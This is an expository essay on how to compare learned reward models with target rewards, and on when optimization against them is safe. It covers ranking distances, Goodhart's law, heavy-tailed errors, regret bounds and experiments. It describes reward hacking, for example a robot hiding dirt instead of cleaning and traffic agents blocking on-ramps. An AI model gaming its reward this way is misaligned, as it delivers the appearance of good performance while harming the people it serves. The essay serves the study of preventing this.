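The gaps between the five replies add up to 44 across all ten pairs. P and Q each reverse a gap of 4, for a rate of 9%. R reverses gaps of 4, 5, 6 and 10, for a rate of 57%, and S's rate is 32%. Each rate equals the ordering's average loss per choice, given earlier, divided by 4.4 points, the average loss from ranking every pair backward.

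If B were worth 9 instead of 6, P's error would lose 1 point and Q's would still lose 4. Q's error would then be worse under the violation rate, but P's would still be worse under top-heavy position weights.

Fan and colleagues had language models play men and women in a simulated Chinese marriage market and score one another as partners. They compared the scores with utilities estimated from an earlier choice experiment. When DeepSeek played the men in markets of ten men and ten women, tau was 0.69, which means that it reversed about 15% of pairs if ties were rare. The violation rate was only 6%. A baseline without the step-by-step preference prompt reversed about 36% of pairs and had a violation rate of 30%. The better prompt therefore reduced the number of errors and left mostly errors between similar candidates. (The prompt described the preferences found in that same experiment, so the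 agreement partly shows that the model followed instructions.)

The weighted rate put the four setups in the same order as tau did, for men and for women. But it can be low even when there are errors at the top of the ranking. In a market of 50 men and 50 women, the violation rate for the men was 5%, yet their top three candidates overlapped with the reference's top three by only 46%. The best candidates were probably close in utility, so confusing them would have added little to the rate.

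A learned reward is most likely to misorder options whose true scores are close. Pukdee and colleagues explain that a moderate error in estimating scores seldom reverses two options that are far apart. In their experiments, spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order made the learned ranking much more accurate when data were scarce, especially on the closest pairs. A plain count of reversed pairs therefore consists mostly of mistakes that matter little to users.

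However, gap weights make the result depend heavily on the target's numbers. If A were worth 100 instead of 10, P's violation rate would rise from 9% to 23% and Q's would fall to 1%, though neither ordering would have changed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from unreliable annotators, reports a weighted accuracy that equals 1 minus the violation rate when there are no ties, and lists this dependence as the metric's drawback.

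An evaluator can also weight errors by the gap in the *learned* reward, which measures how confidently the model is wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded judgments such as "slightly better". Its method made 35% fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. No gap in those errors exceeded 2.5, while the ordinary model's gaps reached 20. Some of that difference could come from the two rewards having different scales, so the drop in the number of errors is easier to interpret.

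### Similarity

Two replies can be equally good and still tell the user to do different things, such as repairing a car or selling it. Swapping them in the ranking adds nothing to the distance under gap weights, even though it changes the advice. Swapping two nearly identical replies can go unnoticed, even at the top of the list.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii allow for this with a dissimilarity D between each pair of options, which must itself be a metric. Their generalized Kendall distance combines it with weights for importance and position:

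K* = Σ wᵢ wⱼ pᵢ pⱼ Dᵢⱼ, over reversed pairs

In K*, w is an option's importance and p is the average penalty for each place it moves between the two lists. If w, p and D all equal 1, K* is the number of reversed pairs. If D is the gap in target value and the other weights are 1, K* is the numerator of the violation rate.

Suppose B, C and D are near-copies, with a dissimilarity of 0.1 from one another, and every other pair has a dissimilarity of 1. R's distance stays at 4, but S's distance falls from 4 to 3.1 because reversing B and C now adds only 0.1.

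The generalized footrule F* measures an option's place by its total dissimilarity from the options ranked above it, so it can penalize an option that hasn't moved. In S, B is still second, but the reply above it has changed from A, which is quite different from B, to C, a near-copy of B. This adds 0.9 to the total. F* is 8 for R and 6 for S.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii prove that neither generalized distance is ever more than three times the other:

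F*/3 ≤ K* ≤ 3F*

With importance or position weights alone, the tighter limits for the unweighted measures still hold. The looser result guarantees little about comparisons between learned orderings. If one ordering is farther from the target than another by K*, but less than nine times as far, the theorem allows it to be closer by F*.

On about 80,000 Yahoo search queries, the correlation between the Kendall distance and the footrule was 0.96 without weights and about 0.98 with position weights. The weighted measures are therefore consistent with each other, but Kumar and Vassilvitskii acknowledge that they had no suitable ground truth for testing whether the measures match what searchers want.

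### How strongly a value is held

Rankings of abstract values also omit the size of the gaps between values. Suppose a user cares a great deal about independence and only slightly about tradition and status. One piece of advice might express independence strongly and the other two values hardly at all, while another might express all three almost equally, but still in the user's order. Both have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the user's values.

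For this reason, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) adds two other measures. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the share of emphasis that the user and the response give to each value. Top-k overlap divides the number of values in both top-k sets by the number in at least one.

The profiles came from a US survey of 959 people, who answered 57 questions about 19 of Schwartz's values. The researchers selected 152 varied profiles and wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict. They personalized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways. The targeted prompt named the two values most relevant to the request and the user, along with relevant values that the user considered unimportant. Steering adjusted the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning trained a small add-on for each value. A second language model then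 rated how strongly each response expressed each value.

| Method | Spearman | Jensen-Shannon (lower is better) | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 0.412 | 0.608 | 0.637 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
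| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.587 |
| Full profile in prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 | 0.445 | 0.573 |
| Demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.368 | 0.530 |
| No personalization | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.367 | 0.530 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the eight methods in the same order as Spearman's correlation, so measuring strength as well did not change which methods were better. Only top-1 overlap changes the order in the middle of the table, placing the full profile in the prompt ahead of fine-tuning alone. The top-3 figures look high even without personalization, probably because each request involved only some of the 19 values.

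A better reason to measure strength is that a large improvement in ranking can come from a change in emphasis that readers barely notice. The targeted prompt nearly tripled the Spearman correlation, from 0.131 to 0.372, but when 51 people rated responses on a six-point scale, they saw the targeted values only slightly more strongly in the personalized ones (4.62 versus 4.44).

None of these measures accounts for similarity between values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. An evaluator could use distances around the circle as Kumar and Vassilvitskii's D, so that swapping two neighboring values would count less than swapping two opposite ones.

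### Who chooses the weights

The main argument for weights is that they let a distance reflect how serious an error is. The main argument against them is that someone has to decide what matters, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose three annotators rank three options ABC, CAB and BCA. With equal weights, the three orderings tie for the smallest total distance from the annotators. Aveni and colleagues show that giving extra weight to one option, here C, makes BCA the only winner. BCA places B above A, although two of the annotators prefer A to B, because that is the only pair without C and so counts for less.

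Position weights can have a similar effect. Farnoud and colleagues consider it an advantage that top-heavy weights let an option rank highly in a pooled list despite a few very negative votes. That may be reasonable for web pages, but in a list of acceptable behaviors for an AI system, those few votes could come from the people the behavior would harm.

Weights also let developers choose a favorable measure. The developer of R could report either weighted distance in the table of position weights, and the developer of S could report either coefficient. The choice can be loosely justified even without such a motive. Vigna preferred 1/rank partly because, in scatter plots, logarithmic weights seemed to give results too close to ordinary tau, and quadratic weights results too far from it. Zouhar and colleagues write that the weighting function "can be arbitrarily set", though they also report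 results for other choices.

Weighted scores are also harder to interpret. On average, a random ordering of the five replies reverses half of the pairs, but its top choice differs from the target's on about 16 of the 26 menus. S differs on 17, so it is slightly worse than chance by that measure, though better than chance by reversed pairs. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) proposes rescaling weighted coefficients so that random orderings average zero.

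Unequal weights can also make estimates noisier, because a few pairs account for most of the score. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, weighting by the five replies' value gaps raises the standard error by 16%. If A were worth 100, it would rise by 51%. The increase is smaller if errors are rarer on the heavily weighted pairs, which Pukdee and colleagues' results suggest is the case. Evaluators can also reduce the noise by collecting more data where the weights are high. Zouhar and colleagues prove that if scores are equally noisy for every AI model, the number of judgments each model gets should be proportional to the square root of its weight, though they note that real scores aren't equally noisy. Under this rule, their weights give the top model five times as many judgments as the fifth.

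Defenders of weights reply that equal weights are also a choice. A plain count of pairwise disagreements considers only menus of two options, so it doesn't suit best-of-n sampling, which usually selects from larger menus. Benchmark accuracy also involves a choice of weights, because it weights each kind of comparison by how often the organizers included it.

This reply seems right, but some weights are still better than others because they follow from facts that others can check. One of Kumar and Vassilvitskii's schemes bases its weights on how often searchers clicked on results in each position. It gives a weight of 0.342 to swapping the first two results and 0.057 to swapping the next two. A developer could similarly count how many options a system usually has to choose from, or how often the policy produces each output. Weights based on such records leave little room for tuning if they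 are published before anyone calculates the scores.

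## What a small distance guarantees under optimization

S is closer to the target than R is by both Spearman's footrule and rank correlation, yet an assistant that always gives its top-ranked reply loses more target value with S than with R.

Developers often optimize less thoroughly than this. The table shows how much less target value best-of-n achieves on average than best-of-n using the target itself, if each draw is equally likely to be any of the five replies.

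| Ordering | Footrule | Spearman's rho | Loss, 2 draws | Loss, 4 draws | Loss, 16 draws | Loss, always top reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 3.78 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0 |
| R | 8 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.92 | 4 |
| S | 6 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2.52 | 4.86 | 5 |

With two draws, the losses follow the same order as the footrule. S does better than R with up to four draws, but R does better with five or more, because the outcome depends more on which reply the learned reward ranks first as the number of draws grows. A distance that puts R and S in a fixed order is therefore wrong for some amount of optimization.

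### A thousand options

Full optimization can fail even when the distance is tiny. Suppose a learned ordering of 1,000 options is correct except that it moves the worst option to the top. An assistant that always gives its top-ranked option will then give the worst one every time. Yet the ordering reverses only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so the normalized Kendall distance is 0.002 and the pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. The worst option moves 999 places and every other option moves one, so the footrule is 1,998 out of a possible 500,000, or about 0.004. Spearman's rho is 0.994.

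With N options, the normalized Kendall distance is 2/N, the normalized footrule is about 4/N, and rho is 1 − 6/(N + 1). As N grows, all three approach perfect agreement, but the loss stays as large as possible. So no threshold on these distances guarantees that full optimization is safe for every number of options. Comparing reward values doesn't solve the problem either, because the Pearson correlation is also 0.994 if both rewards space their values evenly.

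A limited search is much safer. The next table assumes that the target values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that every option is equally likely on each draw.

| Draws | Chance of drawing the misplaced option | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The target value peaks at about 31 draws and then falls. An evaluator who tested 500 random pairs would probably see at most one error, and would have little reason to expect the fall.

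### Normally distributed rewards

A much less accurate learned reward can be safer. Suppose that the target and learned rewards of a random output follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, we can write the target reward T in terms of the learned reward L as

T = ρL + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is standard normal noise that is independent of L.

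The pairwise accuracy follows from a geometric argument. For two random outputs, the differences in T and in L have the same correlation ρ, and the learned reward ranks the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign. We can plot the difference in L against the difference in Z as a point on a plane. With both scaled to the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The lines on which each reward's difference is zero cross at an angle of arccos ρ. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges of that angle, which take up arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. Therefore

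pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.71, this is about 75%.

Best-of-n selects the output with the highest L. On average, this L equals M, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The selection doesn't depend on the noise Z, so Z still averages zero, and the expected gain in target reward is ρM. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyzes best-of-n with a normal model, gives √(2 log n) as an upper bound on M.

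| Draws | M, the gain with a perfect reward | Gain with ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 |

The learned reward gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, but it always achieves 71% of the possible gain, and more draws never make the result worse. The ordering of 1,000 options fails completely even though it gets only one pair in 500 wrong. Pairwise accuracy is therefore not enough to tell errors that average out from a single error that the search will eventually find.

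### Heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived a similar result for a learned reward that equals the target plus independent normal noise. It predicts that the target reward will keep rising with the learned reward. They then checked the prediction on language models, with a large reward model as the target and smaller ones trained on its labels. Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which they ran with up to 60,000 draws, the target score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the target score fits the curve

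d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a common measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors were not simply independent normal noise. They suspect that optimization found outputs unlike those in the reward models' training data.

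The frequency of extreme errors matters too. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as target value plus error, and optimization as keeping only outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the target value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a sufficiently light tail, the expected target value grows without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, the expected target value may rise at first but then returns to the average for unselected outputs, because very high scores almost always come from very large errors. The correlation can be 0.71 in both cases, so it doesn't show a developer which one applies.

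Developers usually penalize KL divergence from the starting policy to limit the damage, but the penalty can fail when the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t² under the starting policy, so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹² outputs. A policy that differs only in producing such outputs once in 100,000 times raises the average learned reward by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed, the same change would require a far larger KL divergence, because the starting policy would produce errors that large far less often.

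Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed reward doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of value in practice.

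The ordering of 1,000 options fails because its one large error belongs to the worst option. Its values are bounded, so it has no heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study dependence between error and value in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, value keeps rising under optimization even when they are correlated. However, the correlation between learned reward and value falls toward zero among the selected outputs. When the overall correlation is 0.71, it is only about 0.26 among outputs that score more than three standard deviations above average. An evaluator who measured agreement only on those outputs might think that optimization had stopped working when it was still helping.

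*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by making large, heavy-tailed errors more likely on outputs of low value. Optimization then drives the value to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the value fall faster in this example, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't measure the danger.

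### Average error and largest error

A reward model's test error is an average, but a search can find the largest error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-n that grows with the largest error. On 1,000 target values that run from 0 to 1, a model can have an average squared error of about 0.001 and a largest error of 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that a cleverer search can't fully avoid this. They combine the average squared error ε² under the starting policy with a coverage number C. For a policy that always gives the best output, C is 1 divided by the chance that the starting policy gives it. For any way of using the learned reward to choose outputs, they prove that there are cases with regret of at least

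¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 1,000 and ε² = 0.001, this is 0.25, a quarter of the full range. If the starting policy gives the best output only once in a million times, the loss can be just as large with an average squared error of one in a million. The researchers also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value, and they propose a method that avoids this decline by limiting how strongly it favors outputs with high learned rewards.

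In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues call low error with high regret an error-regret mismatch. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions permit high regret. Similar problems occur even when developers penalize drift from the starting policy.

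The 1,000 options show why the order of these two statements matters. If the test data cover all the options equally and the average squared error is below 0.0000025, no single error can exceed 0.05, so full optimization loses at most 0.1. But if the worst option makes up only a millionth of the data, a learned reward can rank it first and still have an average squared error of 0.000001. An evaluator can't interpret a low error without knowing how often the test data include the outputs that optimization might find.

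### Regret bounds for EPIC and STARC

EPIC's guarantee also depends on coverage. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of situations and actions, the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the target reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. K must be large enough that, at every step, no move is more than K times as likely under the policies that are optimal for the two rewards as in the sample used to calculate D. The bound holds whatever the rules of the environment, so it also applies to environments that the evaluator hasn't seen. But it covers only fully optimal policies, and not the partly trained ones for which some errors are even helpful.

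K can easily be large enough to make the bound useless. If the sample covers all conceivable moves equally, K can be as large as the number of situations squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 on a grid with 100 squares and five actions. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K), which is 0.0000025 on this grid. Sampling the moves that the optimal policies make would reduce K, but an evaluator rarely has those policies. Agents trained on Mirage failed despite its small distance on random moves. This is consistent with the theorem, because random moves covered those agents' behavior poorly.

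Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can put a *lower* bound on regret in every environment. If the next situation is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance within one environment. Take any two policies, and suppose the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from the first to the second loses at most

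U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d

where d is the STARC distance and the returns are measured by the target. They also prove that some pair of such policies loses at least L times the same range times d. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The theorems require finite numbers of situations and actions, and d must be calculated for the environment where the system will operate.

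This upper bound also covers partial optimization. EPIC has no bound of this form, because ‖R‖ can be large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. EPIC has no lower bound either, because it can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

STARC's guarantee is weak because U can be large. If the 1,000 options are the actions in an environment with one situation, one version of STARC equals √(2 − 2ρ), which is 0.11 for the misplaced option. Full optimization loses the entire range, so U must be at least 9. With a million options, the distance is 0.0035 and U must be at least 289. For N options, U must be at least about √(N/12).

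We can also calculate how high the correlation must be to limit the loss from optimization. Suppose we shift and scale the target and learned values of N options so that each set has an average of zero and a length of 1, and let d be the Euclidean distance between the two sets. If the learned reward ranks b above a, then b can be worse than a under the target by at most √2 × d. The target's range is at least 2/√N, so full optimization loses at most √(N/2) × d of that range. For 1,000 options, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% requires a correlation of about 0.99999 or higher. A language model has vastly more possible replies, which makes this kind of worst-case guarantee unachievable.

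### Why the target reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so we can picture a reward as a direction in which returns rise. Projecting the reward onto the space that the solid occupies removes the parts, such as shaping, that don't affect how policies compare. The angle between two projected rewards is a STARC distance, and when there is only one situation, the cosine of that angle is the Pearson correlation between the rewards.

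Suppose a robot can clean, hide dirt or rest, and starts by spending a third of its time on each. The target reward is 1 for cleaning and 0 for the other two. The learned reward is 1 for cleaning, 1.2 for hiding dirt and 0 for resting, and its angle from the target is 69 degrees. Training that always moves in the direction that increases the learned reward fastest first replaces resting with the other two activities. When no resting is left, the robot cleans 45% of the time and hides dirt 55% of the time, and its target return has risen from 0.33 to 0.45. The learned reward can then increase only if hiding dirt replaces cleaning, so further training lowers the target return to 0.

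The path turns where it reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it. The new direction can lead away from the target even though the original led toward it. A smaller angle makes this less likely, but the risk grows with further optimization because the path meets more faces and gains less learned reward per unit of distance.

This suggests a rule for when to stop. The developer chooses θ, the largest angle that might separate the learned reward from the target, and stops before the first step for which

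gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected learned reward

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step whose gain per unit of distance is below this threshold would lower the return for some target within the angle θ, while a step above the threshold would not lower it for any of them. In the robot example, the threshold is 0.85. The gain per unit of distance is 0.91 while the robot is giving up rest and then drops to 0.14, so training stops at the peak of 0.45.

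The rule can also stop training that would have gone well. If the learned reward gave 0.8 for hiding dirt instead of 1.2, further training would make the robot clean all the time, for a target return of 1. The rule would still stop it at 0.56, even if the developer knew the exact angle. In experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also gives no protection if the real angle is larger than θ. Still, a developer who can bound the angle can use the rule to determine how far it is safe to optimize.

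### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also links the safe amount of optimization to a measure of agreement. The measure is the correlation r between the learned and target rewards on the behavior of a base policy, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning. By the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the learned reward gives a policy with a lower target return than the base policy.

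Let g be the gain in learned return over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the learned reward under the base policy. If r is above zero, the gain in target return, in the target's own standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each action in each situation, we divide the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

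Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over all targets with correlation r and obtain a tighter bound:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For best-of-n with very many possible outputs, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table compares the two bounds for a normally distributed learned reward and r = 0.71. Its second column gives the gain when the target is jointly normal with the learned reward.

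| Draws | Gain if jointly normal | Guaranteed, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1.25 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.71 therefore guarantees an improvement for up to 12 draws, whatever the target looks like elsewhere. Beyond 12 draws, only further assumptions about the errors can rule out harm. For the 1,000 options, r is 0.994 and full optimization has a χ² of 999. Under both bounds, the loss can be as large as about 1.73 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the loss the misplaced option causes.

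Chi-squared (χ²) divergence is also large for the heavy-tailed policy that KL divergence misses. The policy that produced million-point errors once in 100,000 times has a KL divergence of about 0.00015 but a χ² divergence of about 100. Partly for this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL. They also recommend measuring it on the situations a policy reaches as well as on its choices, because small changes in choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

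They tested these penalties in five settings, including traffic control and a chatbot. The learned or hand-written reward correlated with the target under the base policy in every setting, but optimizing it without a penalty always lowered the target return below the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, for example, cars rewarded for average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while other drivers waited indefinitely. With the χ² penalty, the target return rose above the base policy's in all five settings. For the chatbot, it rose from 16.37 to 16.94, compared with 16.81 under the usual KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. With five runs each, the gap between the two penalties is too small to be strong evidence that one is better. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by checking the target return, which a developer usually can't do.

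Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst target that has the assumed correlation. Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained by the earlier method. They also found that the earlier method's network for estimating the divergence had not trained long enough, so its policies sometimes visited situations that the base policy never reached, where the correlation puts no limit on the loss. Their method still needs a value for r. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A developer who sets r too high will get a guarantee that doesn't cover the real target.

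## Which measures have predicted results after training

A distance that guarantees very little in the worst case could still predict results well in ordinary cases. To test this, researchers use the distance to score several reward models, optimize a policy with each one, and check whether the reward models with better scores gave better results.

### Ten reward models from one dataset

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared ten measures in this way. They trained ten reward models on the same collection of about 112,000 comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the target for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of target and learned reward. The researchers optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct with every reward model, once by best-of-n with 1,280 draws and once by PPO, a standard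 reinforcement learning method. The outcome for each combination was

gain in target reward from optimizing the learned reward / gain from optimizing the target itself

Most of the measures use five responses to each prompt and are averaged over prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the outcome. The ± figures show how much the correlation varied over 64 draws of responses.

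| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Kendall tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
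| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |
| Accuracy, only two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |

Best-of-5 is the share of the possible gain in target reward that comes from keeping whichever of five responses has the highest learned reward. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that response's place in the target ordering. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a measure from search engine research, gives the most credit for placing good items near the top.

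Pearson, Spearman and Kendall performed almost equally, so it made no visible difference whether the evaluator compared values, compared ranks or counted reversed pairs. But this was an easy test for all three, because the targets were reward models trained in the same way as the learned ones. Their scores probably lacked the very uneven gaps that make these coefficients disagree.

The measures that depend mostly on the top response did no better, even though best-of-n with 1,280 draws depends heavily on what the learned reward ranks first. This is probably because the best of five responses is still an ordinary response, so we can learn little from it about the rare outputs that a search through 1,280 would find.

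Small differences in the table probably mean nothing. Accuracy over all ten pairs is a rescaled Kendall tau when there are no ties, so the two should predict the outcome equally well. Their correlations with the outcome differ by 0.009 for best-of-n and 0.015 for PPO, more than those of Pearson, Spearman and Kendall differ from one another. Ties were rare, so this is probably sampling noise. The ± figures also leave out the uncertainty from having only ten reward models and from training each policy once. In the main experiment, which had no penalty on drifting from the starting policy, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.61. When Wen and colleagues later varied the penalty using the same reward models, the setting with no penalty gave 0.48.

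### More responses or different responses

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy by 0.021 with best-of-n and 0.029 with PPO. These gains are several times the spread among Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Using five responses also cut the estimate's variation between draws by more than half.

Five responses also take more work to label than two, because they form ten pairs instead of one. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, holding the total number of responses fixed. Adding responses to each prompt was generally better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise judgments and added realistic labeling errors. More responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, though returns diminished quickly, and gave no clear benefit for PPO. An evaluator who pays for each judgment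 therefore has less reason to collect long rankings than the table suggests.

The responses being compared seem to matter more than either choice. Accuracy on the original pairs from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated with best-of-n results at 0.753, higher than any measure in the table. It correlated with PPO results at 0.610, lower than any measure in the table except calibration error. When the researchers sorted responses by target reward, best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results from pairs of a very good and a middling response. They suggest that PPO optimized harder and so pushed the policy into the region where only good responses remain.

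The subject of the prompts mattered too. For best-of-n on math prompts, accuracy on math correlated at 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on any other category correlated at 0.34 at most. With PPO, accuracy on math correlated at only 0.15 with results on math. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can affect its results on another.

### Chatterjee's ξ

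The highest figures in both columns belong to ξ, a coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed to detect whether one quantity depends on another. The evaluator lines up the responses in the target's order, writes down each one's rank R under the learned reward, and adds up the jumps between neighbors:

ξ = 1 − 3 × Σ |R(i+1) − R(i)| / (N² − 1)

The target's own order of five replies has four jumps of 1, so ξ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, the highest possible value for a list of this length. ξ is 0.375 for P and Q and 0.125 for R and S.

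The completely reversed ordering EDCBA also has four jumps of 1, so it gets 0.5 too. A learned reward that ranks everything backward therefore scores as well as a perfect match, and better than P, which makes one mistake. That is reasonable for a coefficient meant to detect any kind of dependence, but it rules out ξ as a measure of whether a reward model has learned the right values. This flaw probably caused little trouble in the experiment, because reversing some of the training labels makes a reward model less accurate without reversing its whole ranking. Still, ξ's lead over Kendall tau, 0.012 with best-of-n and 0.002 with PPO, is too small to justify accepting the flaw.

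### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives through the Bradley-Terry formula match how often its predictions are correct. For example, it should be right on about 70% of the pairs where it gives its prediction a 70% probability. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that better-calibrated reward models also tend to be more accurate on RewardBench 2. The relationship is strong but imperfect, and weakest for math and following precise instructions.

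They leave the effect on training to future work. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error was almost unrelated to the outcome, which is discouraging. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its calibration but not which response it ranks first, so best-of-n gives the same result. Calibration could still be worth measuring for other purposes, such as deciding when to ask a person.

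### Votes on trained chatbots

The targets in these experiments were reward models, which may be easier to imitate than people. Frick and colleagues tested nine well-known reward models against human opinion. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt and reward model, they labeled the top-scoring response as preferred and the response at a randomly drawn rank as rejected. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones without scoring any new outputs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three unaltered ones.

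Pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted how well people liked the trained chatbots. Frick and colleagues report that their benchmark overall had a correlation of 0.77 with this outcome. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average, which fits the idea that training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive power.

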